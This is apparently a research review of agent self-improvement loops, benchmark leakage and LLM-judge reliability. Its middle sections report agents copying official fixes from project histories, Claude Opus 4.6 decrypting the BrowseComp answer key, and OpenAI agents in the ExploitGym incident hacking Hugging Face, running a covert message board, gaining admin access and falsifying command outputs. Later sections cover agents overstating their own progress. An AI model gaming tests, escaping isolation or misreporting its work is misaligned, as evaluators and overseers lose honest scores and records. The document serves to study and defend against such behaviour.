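The same update also shows that copied answers can make an agent worse at new tasks. A test question about a Korean boy group's debut album contained the word "album", so the agent retrieved the Lady Gaga memory. As a result, it no longer selected the paragraph that named the group's founder. Over the whole test set, the update lowered the score from 54.55% to 48.00%, with 13 questions getting worse and none better.

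A greedy loop can also accept a bad update without copying anything. In a programming experiment, one update added an instruction for the agent to check its program against the first example in the problem before finishing. On 40 validation problems, four scores rose and two fell, raising the average from 60.5% to 64.5%, but on 300 test problems the average dropped from 75.1% to 67.0%. In one test problem, the task was to find the possible number of days off in a Martian year. The first example was a year of exactly two weeks, and the updated agent's program ignored leftover days when counting the maximum.

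A rise of 4 points on 40 problems is weak evidence in any case. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran web-browsing agents three times under the same conditions. On 180 tasks involving the software site GitLab, the best and worst runs of an ordinary agent differed by 4.4 points. For an agent that updated a memory as it worked, the difference was 7.8 points, and 10.4 on a set of 48 tasks.

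### TRUST: demanding evidence before accepting an update

Gao, Qi and Cui propose an acceptance test called TRUST. Each round compares the candidate with the current agent on up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200, testing the null hypothesis that the candidate is at least 10 points worse.

The test works like a series of bets against that hypothesis. It starts with a capital of 1. For each task, D is the candidate's score minus the current agent's, between −1 and 1, and Y = (1 + D)/2. The test then updates its capital:

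new capital = old capital × [1 + η(Y − u)/u]

Here η is the share of the capital at stake, and u is the highest average Y that the hypothesis allows, which is 0.45 for tasks the loop has not used before. If η is 0.5, a complete win multiplies the capital by 1.61, a tie by 1.06 and a complete loss by 0.5. A tie counts slightly in the candidate's favour because a candidate that is 10 points worse should lose more often than it wins. In practice, TRUST averages four bet sizes.

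If the candidate is at least 10 points worse, the expected capital never exceeds 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. TRUST accepts the candidate when the capital reaches 1/α, where α is the round's share of an overall error budget of 0.30. By default the first of 30 rounds gets 0.01, so the capital must reach 100. With η at 0.5, that would take ten complete wins in a row. A language model reads the history and gives promising candidates a larger share of the budget, but the guarantee doesn't depend on those choices.

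Gao, Qi and Cui prove that, on average, at most 30% of accepted updates will be worse by 10 points or more. The proof assumes that reusing validation tasks makes a bad candidate look better by at most a chosen amount, β. TRUST raises u by β times the chance that the next task is reused. In the main experiments, β was 0.01, or about 2 points of score difference.

The guarantee assumes a value for β, the amount that reuse leaks, without estimating it from data. The bit-counting bound can't justify such a small value. For 200 items and 30 rounds of one-bit feedback, the bound is about 0.25, and the component that proposed updates received much more detailed feedback than one bit per round. The assumption may still be reasonable for an ordinary refiner, but an agent that stores past answers could easily violate it.

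They compared TRUST with a greedy rule and with PACE, which tests each update separately, on three datasets with two models. Averages over the six combinations were:

| Rule | Accepted updates that did not improve the test score | Improving updates accepted | Final gain on test tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 50.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 14.3% | 24.8 |

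TRUST greatly reduced the share of inferior updates, although PACE reduced it further. The effect on the final result was much smaller. TRUST finished only 1.2 points ahead of the greedy rule on average, and the greedy rule did better in two of the six combinations. One reason is that the starting agent had planted weaknesses, such as an instruction to answer with the first title it saw. Repairing these brings a large gain under any rule that accepts the repair. An agent that starts out good has less room to improve and can lose more from a bad update, so TRUST might be more useful for such an agent.

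The tolerance for a 10-point loss is also partly a necessity. When Gao, Qi and Cui set it to zero on HotpotQA, TRUST accepted no updates in 30 rounds, because 40 tasks per round did not provide enough evidence that any candidate was better.

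## How do agents reach answers that were withheld?

An agent that finds the answer key to a hidden test can score 100% in one attempt, while a competitor who submits random answers needs scores on 100 answer sheets to reach about 60%. Agents have found answers in the history of software projects, in cached results, on the open web, in grading code and in notes from other agents. Often the answers were already public, and the benchmark's designers had relied on nobody looking for them.

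### Scale AI's audit of passing runs

Most reports of this kind of cheating describe a few striking cases. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, measured how common it is. They work at the data company Scale AI and examined 3,810 runs in which an agent had passed its task, from 29 combinations of model and benchmark. Each run got one of three labels:

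| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | The solution shows the ability the task was meant to test | An agent writes a working repair itself |
| Unearned | The agent passed without meeting the requirements, but there is too little evidence that it exploited the evaluation | An agent had to add tests to an existing file and put them in a new one |
| Unearned violation | The agent knowingly used a trick that affected its grade, or that it meant to affect its grade | An agent had to write a test file and copied the published version of that file |

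A program first scans each run for warning signs, such as commands that read a project's history. A judge model then reads the run and assigns a label. A second judge challenges that label by looking for violations in passes the first judge called legitimate and testing the evidence against the other passes. If the two disagree, another model decides. This review changed 7.9% of the labels.

To check the judges, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs. They agreed on 31, and the judges matched all 31 of those labels. This result is encouraging, but it leaves out the eight runs the researchers disagreed on, which were the hardest for people to classify. Even with no errors in 31 runs, the true error rate could be as high as 9%.

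On the simpler question of whether a pass was legitimate, the two researchers agreed in 34 of the 39 runs, or 87%. Their published kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25, which means that two people labelling at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 83% of the time. One researcher was consistently harsher than the other, so the verdict on a borderline case depends a good deal on who is judging.

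### The rise and fall on SWE-Bench Pro

By far the most violations came from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software tasks. Luo and colleagues compared models from the same company on tasks that both earlier models had passed, limiting the newest model's tasks to those it also passed.

| Model | Tasks compared | Confirmed violations | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% | 15–38% |
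| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% | 60–84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% | 4–25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% | 1–7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% | 59–76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% | 0–4% |

Agents cheated mostly by using the project's history, which may still contain the official fix. Xiaomi removed the same kind of leak from its training tasks.

The increase from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 is too large to be chance. Fable 5 cheated on 25 tasks where Opus 4.7 had not, and the reverse happened on only one task. If anything, the table understates the increase, because Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and Fable 5 had one, and a task counts as a violation if any passing attempt was a violation.

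The fall is harder to interpret because the runs differed in their access to project histories and the internet. If the newest models ran in more restricted environments, they had fewer opportunities to cheat, so Luo and colleagues call the comparison descriptive and do not attribute the fall to better alignment.

The rates also depend heavily on the benchmark. SWE-Bench Pro accounts for 125 of the 170 violations in the matched comparisons. Fable 5's rate was 73% on that benchmark, 10% on a test-writing benchmark, 1% on Terminal-Bench and 0% on MCP Atlas, which tests the use of online tools. A figure such as 73%, measured when the fix was accessible, is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model cheats in general.

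### What happens to the score when the cheating stops

A model that stops copying fixes may fail some of the tasks it used to pass. The full SWE-Bench Pro samples show how misleading the resulting drop in score can be:

| Model | Tasks attempted | Passed | Passed legitimately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 (74%) | 13 (19%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 (51%) | 32 (46%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 (100%) | 31 (30%) |
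| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 (92%) | 92 (88%) |

Fable 5.1 scored 23 points lower than Fable 5 but had more than twice as many legitimate passes. A developer who saw only the scores would have concluded that Fable 5.1 was worse at programming.

The last column probably understates what the older models could do, since an agent that copied a fix might also have been able to write one. Fable 5.1 passed 24 of the 36 matched tasks on which Fable 5 cheated, at least 20 of them without a confirmed violation. GPT-6 Astra passed at least 63 of the 71 tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated. An honest agent could therefore solve most of these tasks, though the newer models may simply be more skilled than the older ones.

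GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score also calls for some caution, because GPT-5.1 Codex, a much older model, passed all 104 tasks too. This suggests that the sample favoured tasks these two models could pass. If so, almost any other model would score a little lower.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the BrowseComp answers

Removing a project's history is fairly easy, but keeping answers from an agent is harder when the test requires web access. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are difficult to find online, and an agent has to look for them on the same web where people discuss the benchmark.

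In *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, Anthropic reports 11 problems on which a team of Opus 4.6 agents took its answer from benchmark materials. In most cases, the answer had leaked through ordinary sources such as papers and blog posts. But on two problems, the model suspected it was taking a test, worked out which one, and recovered the answer key.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes how the model went through a list of known benchmarks, ruled one out after checking 122 of its questions, and then identified BrowseComp. BrowseComp's encrypted answers are public, and so is the password, which is in the benchmark's source code. The model found a readable copy of the file and decrypted all 1,266 answers. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026), one such episode used about 40.5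 million tokens, 38 times the median.

The same article reports unintended solution rates of 0.87% for teams of agents and 0.24% for single agents, or 11 and 3 of 1,266 problems. The teams' 11 include ordinary leaks as well as the two deliberate recoveries, which alone amount to 0.16%. Teams may well be more likely to find leaks because they search more pages, but these counts are weak evidence of that. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time.

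The effect on the score was small. When Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran the 11 problems, Opus 4.6 still solved eight, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also found 11 such problems for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved five on the rerun. Its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

Leaks can also accumulate as agents search. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* mentions shopping sites that create a permanent page from any search query, even when no product matches. An agent's query about a BrowseComp question can therefore become a public page that later agents can find.

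### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained the answers to a test within hours and then spent days trying to find out how they would be graded. The test was ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and some may be impossible.

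OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but the agents could install software from a shared internal store. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reconstructs what followed. An agent with an impossible task used the store to leave a message that other agents found. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

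Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that within four hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them the answer to any task.

The agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a further check that the agent obtained the flag through the intended weakness. They therefore did not simply submit the flags. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so a copied flag would have passed, but the agents believed that the check would fail them and that merely having seen a flag could count against them. They set out to learn how the scorer worked and to make a copied flag look legitimate. Some ended their own runs so that others could learn what happened after a submission.

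About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, to look for records of other ExploitGym runs. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, since many were already sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

OpenAI's explanation has changed somewhat. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* points out that the company's first statement, on 21 July, described agents trying to obtain test solutions. In its August post, OpenAI still calls the search for solutions a primary driver, but adds that most agents already had the correct flag and kept going because of the supposed check. The two motives can coexist, and Greenblatt found several in the agents' reasoning, most commonly learning about the scorer.

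This complicates the advice to withhold the measure as well as the key. The agents already had the key, and they next tried to find out what they did not know about the measure. Publishing the real scoring rule would have removed their reason to look, but the agents would also have learned that a copied flag was enough.

### Agents that reached the grading system

Some agents reached the evaluation system itself. OpenAI reports that on 19 July agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters and reached credentials stored in the cloud. According to the company's technical report, agents also took control of connections to a live test that other agents were using. METR's investigation stopped at 13 July, so it neither confirms nor contradicts this account.

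Agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done. METR found false command outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them apparently small trials. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the graders and monitors use a different record from the one METR received.

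The investigation had other limits. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and could not query the main model involved. They relied on AI agents to read most of the material, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way to read the original, copied it, and earned a reward. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of cheating increased during training runs that contributed to the model. In most cases, the agents found answers on public websites or in version histories.

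Instructions help, but they can't replace isolation. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's production harness and system prompt reduced the model's tendency to break into other systems to less than 1% of the original rate. But many agents in the July incident recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway.

Agents can also use what other companies' agents leave behind. OpenAI reports that in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. The institute considers it a possible cause that it had not told the agents exactly how they could use the internet.

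### Closing a route and closing a channel

OpenAI had already tried to stop its agents from communicating. On 5 and 6 July, after heavy agent activity had brought down the software store, OpenAI staff removed the shared password, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the store. Rebuilding it erased an earlier message board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had used other methods to reach the internet again and start a new message board.

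Luo and colleagues distinguish two ways a repair can succeed. It achieves route closure if repeating the recorded exploit no longer retrieves the protected information. It achieves empirical channel closure if new attempts don't reach the information by any route. A claim of empirical channel closure holds only for the agents, harnesses and number of attempts that the developer tested.

Researchers repaired three tasks, including one from SWE-Bench Pro in which an agent had read protected material in the project's history. They blocked that route, and the recorded exploit failed as intended. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. After the researchers removed the copy, two models made further attempts. One attempt passed legitimately, and none accessed the hidden test.

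A few attempts that find no leak are weak evidence that a channel is closed. If each attempt has a one-in-seven chance of finding a leak, eight attempts will all miss it 29% of the time. A developer would need 20 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the leak at least once.

In another task, from a set of professional computer tasks called Agents' Last Exam, the agent had to reconstruct the description of an industrial robot from its parts. Three models had passed by downloading a published description, each from a different place. Blocking those three addresses would have left every other copy available, so the researchers cut off internet access. Each model then made three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed. That pass was legitimate, so the task could still be solved without internet access and was still useful as a measurement.

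The remaining repair, on a task from the software tool Ansible, shows that a change has to affect the environment the agent uses. One configuration field contained the identifier of the official fix, but the evaluation system never ran it, so deleting the field would have looked like a repair without changing anything. The researchers had to remove the fix from the project's history instead.

### Searching for flaws before agents use them

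An audit of passing runs finds a flaw only after an agent has used it. Developers can also use an agent to look for flaws in advance, as Xiaomi did with its "hack agent". Luo and colleagues describe two larger efforts. BenchJack, an automated auditor, scored almost perfectly on nine of ten benchmarks without solving the intended tasks. In a "hacker-fixer loop", one agent tries to pass tasks dishonestly, another repairs the grader, and a third checks that honest solutions still pass. An attacker given only the task description could exploit 16% of 1,968 tasks in five benchmarks. On KernelBench, the repairs cut the attacker's success rate from 62% to zero.

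These searches find flaws that agents could exploit, while an audit of real runs shows which ones they have exploited. A benchmark's published scores may be sound despite a serious flaw if no agent has used it yet. How much an advance search finds also depends on the agent that runs it. Fable 5 took many shortcuts that Opus 4.7 had left alone, and an attacker built on an older model might likewise miss flaws that a newer one would find. This is a reason to repeat the search with each new model.

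The difficulty of the test tasks also matters. Opus 4.6 recovered the BrowseComp key in unusually long runs, and OpenAI's agents were more likely to use the message board when they were allowed to reason more. Most of their discussion there was about tasks that no model had solved. A quick check on easy tasks would probably have found nothing in either case. A better way to test isolation would be to give the newest model an impossible task and the largest budget it will ever have, then see where it looks for the answer.

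## Can a judge be independent of the agent it grades?

An agent that never finds the answer key can still get a high score for poor work if the judge model makes the same mistakes as the agent. Developers often give the judge its own prompt and run it as a separate process, which limits what the judge can read and change. But if the judge and the agent are copies of one model, they still have the same weights and tend to misjudge the same answers.

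### Why a second judge adds less than expected

Suppose two judges each err on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both err on 10% × 10% = 1% of cases. If the errors are correlated, with error rate p and correlation ρ, the formula is

P(both err) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second judge then repeats 55% of the first judge's errors instead of 10%.

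Correlations of this size occur in practice. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling products in online shops, the errors of 21 judges had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family (related models from one developer) and 0.34 between families. For judges that err 10% of the time, this would mean:

| Pair of judges | Correlation | Both err | First judge's errors that the second repeats |
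|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| Different families | 0.34 | 4.1% | 41% |
| Same family | 0.53 | 5.8% | 58% |

A judge from another family is a better check than a sibling, but much worse than an independent one.

Adding more judges doesn't solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

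effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. Panels are still useful because a developer rarely knows in advance which judge is best. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members.

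### An author and a judge with the same history

An early experiment, in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), tested what happens when one model is both judge and author, with a different prompt for each role. It started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, then the author rewrote it. Afterward, three human graders per essay scored every version using the same rubric.

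With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The gap depended on how much of the history the author and judge were each given. When both were given only the last round, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and they diverged more when both were given the last three. When one was given a single round and the other three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and human graders' scores for its essays rose in the later rounds.

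Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model. This explanation is incomplete, because when they gave each essay to a fresh copy of the GPT-3.5 judge that had seen none of the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones. That copy had the same weights, so the shared conversation must have contributed to the inflation. They never tried a judge from another model family, and with 23 essays per setting, a real gap may not have reached statistical significance.

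### Fresh sessions in newer models

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found a related effect across ten models. A model often rated its own action, such as a patch it had written, more favourably in the same conversation than in a new one where the identical action appeared in a user's message.

The bias was larger for faulty patches, which makes the ratings less useful. In a new conversation, GPT-5 rated a working patch above a faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated its patch in the next turn, and to 89% in the same response. More reasoning did not reliably help. Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect, so hiding the author's name is unlikely to help much either.

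The bias was weak or absent when another model or a person produced the work. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on a fixed set of examples may therefore overestimate how reliably it will review its own output.

A new session is an easy remedy, but its benefit is uncertain. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and writing. The score was F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly different from the fresh one. Because the errors were planted rather than the model's own, the bias that Khullar and colleagues describe may have been weak here. Each kind of review missed more than 70% of the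 errors.

### Judges from another family

Tanveer (2026) compared reviewers in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad maths problems, and a reviewer without the reference answers accepted or rejected each solution. Gemini could revise each rejected solution once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Correct at the end |
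|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 |
| Gemini itself | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 52 |

Gemini graded its own answers too harshly rather than too leniently. This did little damage only because it usually kept its answer when its objection was mistaken. It changed three correct answers, all to wrong ones.

The outside reviewer produced the only significant gain over no review, but its lead over self-review could be due to chance (p = 0.24). The reviewers also differ in ability, not just family. Llama came from a third family but could solve almost none of the problems, and its reviews changed no final answers, so coming from a different family is of little use if the reviewer can't follow the work.

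Evidence that judges favour their own model family is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that judges were modestly lenient towards models from their own family. But when judges looked for reward hacking in the 1,258 agent runs of *BAITBENCH* (2026), the estimated family effects were below 3 percentage points and may have been zero.

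Some of what looks like favouritism is probably inability. A model that can't solve a problem is likely to answer it wrongly and then miss the error when grading. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared judges with others of similar ability, which removed nearly all the measured self-preference on one set of maths problems. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a significant self-preference remained for 7 of 11 models. Whether the cause is favouritism or inability, the judge in a refinement loop passes errors that the agent is prone to make.

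A second judge can still help show whether a gain is real. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) used one model to review and edit research papers for ten rounds, which could raise the overall score of 36% of 984 papers. The same model gave the advice and the score, so the rise alone doesn't show that the papers improved. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used an agent that could run new experiments to revise 30 papers, and a reviewer with no memory of earlier rounds scored each version. As an outside check, a separate automated reviewer, whose comments the agent never saw, also gave later versions higher scores.

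This is good evidence that the revisions did more than suit the first reviewer's preferences. The kinds of improvement are also plausible, since the agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution but only 2 of 18 in the underlying ideas. However, no people graded the revised papers, and the two automated reviewers may miss the same flaws.

An outside judge is not necessarily more accurate either. Lumer and colleagues repeated their citation check with a judge from another company. It was less lenient than the original judge but agreed with the human no more often on whether a page supported a claim.

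### Errors that fool several judges

Correlations measured on ordinary answers may understate the problem in a loop, because optimisation changes which errors the agent makes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on school maths, using the model's own verdicts as the reward and no reference answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

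Other judges then examined the wrong answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three must accept | 44% | 55% |

Training against one judge had made the errors more convincing to models from other families. Using the three-judge panel as the reward was worse, and the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

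Changing the judge's procedure worked much better than changing its model family. When the Qwen judge had to write down its own answer before using the agent's, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. It still accepted 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer. The successful method requires a judge that can solve the task, and Qwen could solve 93% of these problems. On harder programming tasks, committing to an answer first made the smallest judge worse. The method also requires answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most research reports.

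Zhou kept accuracy low by preventing the trained model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was about 9 to 13 points instead of 74. The 74-point gap is therefore most relevant to tasks that an agent usually fails.

Judges can also make the same error because they use the same rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that stronger judges reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. When the rubric left out important faults, judges that used it preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

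### Attempts to repair PROCTOR's judge

Developers can also try to correct the judge. In Wahi's code-quality suite, a judge rated software directories from 1 to 5 and was often too generous. It gave a service that never released its memory a 4 for robustness, where an engineer had given it a 1. In another directory, the judge noticed code that silently discarded every error but mistook it for defensive programming and praised it.

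Wahi tried to fix this over six rounds. The number of exact matches follows from the published percentages:

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches (of 54) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
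| 5 | Score limits for unclosed subscriptions | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Rewriting the rubric four times brought no progress. The last change kept the same rubric but had the judge write its reasons before its score. A language model writes its response in sequence, so reasons written after the score can justify it but can't affect it.

The explanation is plausible, but the gain is five directories in a single run, and the new total is only three higher than the original prompt's. Even if no directory went from a match to a mismatch, a rise of five has about a 6% chance of being luck in a two-sided test. Asking for reasons first takes almost no extra effort, so developers may as well do it.

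The repaired judge was still unreliable. It scored 51.9% on the full set, well below the 80% it reached on the directories used for tuning. A model supplied most of the reference ratings, so closer agreement may also partly reflect similar errors by the two models.

### Retrying until the auditor agrees

PROCTOR's auditor is a second judge. The optimiser keeps the auditor's objections across up to three drafts of an edit, which helps when an edit is sound but badly worded, but also teaches the optimiser what this particular auditor will accept.

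Suppose the auditor wrongly approves 10% of harmful edits. The chance that at least one of three unrelated attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. But the auditor's objections can help the optimiser. For example, if the auditor says that a rule is too specific, the optimiser may describe the same rule in more general terms. If the chances of approval are then 10%, 20% and 40% over the three attempts, the total becomes 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 57%.

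Giving the auditor a fresh session for each draft does not prevent this, because the optimiser still has the objections to earlier drafts. Using a different auditor for the final draft would help to the extent that its errors are independent of the first auditor's. PROCTOR instead reruns the training cases, which tests the edit's effect rather than its wording.

### Loops that mistake stagnation for progress

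Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, published in July, tested whether a stronger judge could make up for missing evidence. An agent edited a website to increase sign-ups, which a simulation calculated from features such as page size and the number of steps. The agent could not reach the simulation. Three versions of the loop differed in what decided whether to keep a change. Each ran three times for six cycles:

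| What decided | Unhelpful changes accepted | Helpful changes accepted | Final sign-ups (33 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 77 |
| A stronger judge | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 87 |
| Measured sign-ups | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the cycles produced none. The judge could read every file, each change and its own earlier verdicts, and it had instructions to reject changes by default. Still, 44% of the changes it accepted lowered sign-ups. For instance, it approved a short piece of social proof (evidence that other people use the service) above the sign-up button, which reduced sign-ups by 10.

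The 44% is only four of nine changes, so the exact figure means little. In a second task, success depended on five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as an email field and exactly three steps. The same judge accepted no unhelpful changes there. It could evidently check a page but could not determine how visitors would respond.

The design partly determined the outcome, because no reader of the files could have known the simulation's formula. The comparison is still realistic, since plausible changes to websites often fail, which is why companies run experiments on them. The comparison also suggests that a judge needs separate evidence more than a separate process. That evidence can be limited. When the agent learned only whether the loop had accepted a change, and not the number of sign-ups, the final result was 110 instead of 113.

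Measured outcomes are proxies too. Removing an email verification step raised the number of sign-ups, but the judge objected that it would only add unverified ones. A real company might well have agreed with the judge.

Park and Choi designed the experiment after seeing a similar problem in a commercial web service. Over six weeks, the service's loop accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, mostly because they produced new analysis, while visitors, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. This is a single case without a control, but it shows that such a loop can run for weeks before anyone compares its log with business results.

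### Developers who carry the key back

People can undo the separation between agent and evaluator without changing the software. For example, a developer of the contract agent might open the held-out cases it failed, see that it missed a notice period in an annex, and add an instruction to check annexes for notice periods. The agent's instructions would then contain information from the answer key, even though the refiner never read it.

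The new instruction may be good, but the held-out case can no longer show whether it is, because the developer wrote the instruction to pass that case.

PROCTOR blocks this route for its own components by passing on only the total pass rate from the holdout. With 19 held-out cases, the pass rate has 20 possible values, so it reveals at most 4.3 bits. A list of which cases passed can reveal 19 bits, and a developer who reads the failed cases also sees the expected answers. Passing on only the total therefore gives little protection if the people who edit the agent can open the full results.

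Wahi's work on the judge has the same weakness. The score limits in rounds 3 and 5 address memory leaks and unclosed subscriptions, which the judge had underrated in directories Wahi examined. Wahi then measured the new prompts on the same suite. The limits did not raise the score, but even if they had, the rise would have been weak evidence about other code.

Researchers can do this in their own experiments too. In a first version of Park and Choi's website study, the judge received truncated input, and 17% of the changes it accepted on the task with visible requirements were unhelpful. When they gave it the full input, a list of changes and its past verdicts, the rate fell to zero on the same task. The repair was sensible, but a new task would have tested it better. Tanveer also changed the set-up after partial results were available, because 29% of one reviewer's responses were empty.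 Tanveer applied the change to all reviewers, regenerated every review and left out the earlier results. This leaves less room to pick a favourable version, though all 100 problems stayed the same.

A team can't always avoid reading held-out failures, since they often reveal a broken test or a wrong label. Once someone has read a held-out case and changed the agent because of it, the team should move that case to the training set and replace it with one that nobody working on the agent has seen. This is hard to sustain with a small suite, because a team with eight held-out contracts could use up all of them in one afternoon of debugging.

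## Can agents improve when there is no answer key?

Some teams have no held-out cases. A company may want an agent to send invoices or write a supplier strategy when nobody has prepared correct results to compare against. The loop then gets neither answers nor scores based on them, a stricter condition than gold-free refinement. Models from 2023 mostly got worse when they reviewed their own answers without labels, so the loop needs another source of information.

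### Verify by Doing

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives one model two main roles with separate harnesses. The actor does the task. The evaluator inspects the result with tools, for example by reading the cells of a workbook or looking up a customer record. Both roles' instructions, skills and rubrics can change during the task, while the model's weights stay the same.

In the first round, the actor attempts the task twice, the evaluator inspects both attempts, and the system keeps the better one. An editor, played by the same model, then proposes changes to one or both harnesses. Each of the two later rounds has four steps:

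1. The current actor and the proposed actor each make a fresh attempt.
2. The current evaluator and the proposed evaluator inspect the same attempts. Their reports list what they checked, what they observed and which requirements each attempt met.
3. A reviewer compares the two reports twice, in both orders. The proposed evaluator replaces the current one only if the reviewer prefers its report both times.
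4. The system uses the surviving evaluator's findings to select the best attempt so far. The proposed actor replaces the current one only if its own fresh attempt wins, with clear support in two comparisons.

The last rule judges the quality of an output separately from the value of a change to the agent. In a task about support tickets, both attempts in the third round failed, but a revised evaluator picked out a successful attempt from the second round. That attempt was the right output to choose, but its success was no reason to adopt a new actor. The loop also can't alter the request, the reviewer's instructions or the acceptance rules.

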